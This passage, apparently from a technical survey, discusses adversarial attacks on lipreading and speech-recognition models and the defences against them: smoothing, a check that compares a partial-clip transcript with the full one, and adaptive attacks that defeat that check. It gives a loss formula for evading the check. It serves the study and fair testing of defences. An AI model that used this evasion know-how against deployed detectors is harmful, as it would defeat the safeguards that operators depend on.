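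Agreement of 99% is optimistic for sentences. If noise changes one ambiguous letter in some copies and a different letter in others, there may be no complete transcript that wins half the votes, and then the formula guarantees nothing. Smoothing could still resist larger perturbations in practice than theory guarantees. Testing this would require an attack that averages its gradients over the noise, and nobody appears to have tried one on a lipreading model.

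### Comparing part of the clip with the whole

Yang, Li and colleagues proposed a check that needs no proof and no new training. The operator transcribes the whole recording and its first half separately, then compares the half's transcript with the beginning of the full one. For an ordinary recording, the two should mostly agree. An attacker tunes the perturbation to produce the target from the whole recording, so it may not work on only half. On DeepSpeech, the check separated altered from clean recordings with an AUC of 0.930 on one corpus and 0.936 on another.

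Unlike the synchrony detector, this check can be used on silent video. The first 38 frames of a clip forged to say "place red at C zero again" should be transcribed as roughly "place red at". Lipreaders depend more on context than speech recognizers do, and half a clip supplies less of it, so the check might raise more false alarms in lipreading, though nobody seems to have measured this.

Yang and colleagues devised attacks that took the check into account, and reported that none could get past it. But *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) fooled the defence's most difficult version, which chooses the cutting point at random.

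In the notation used so far, such an attack minimises

L(f(x + δ), t) + Σ_k L(f((x + δ)_k), t_k)

where (x + δ)_k is the first k frames of the altered clip and t_k is the part of the target that belongs there. The check relies on the attacker optimising only the whole recording. Once the loss includes the shorter versions, gradient descent works on them too. The extra conditions may require a more noticeable perturbation, so a defence that fails in this way can still make an attack more expensive.

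Stopping existing attacks is a weak test of a defence, because those attacks make no attempt to avoid it. Abdullah and colleagues treat stopping them as the minimum for a viable defence. A stronger test uses attacks designed to avoid the defence, and it is especially appropriate when the attacker is white-box, since such an attacker already has the model and could well have the code around it. An independent attempt counts for more, because the developers of a defence may give up on attacking it too early. *WaveGuard* (2021), a later paper on audio defences, claims that some of its transformations withstand an attacker with complete knowledge of them, but Yang and colleagues had made a similar claim for their check.

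A fair test on a lipreading model would give the attacker the weights, the face detector, the codec settings and the defence, and withhold only the random draws. The experimenter should also raise the perturbation budget until the attack succeeds. With no limit, the attacker could replace the mouth with footage of someone saying the target sentence, so if the attack still fails, its search is faulty.
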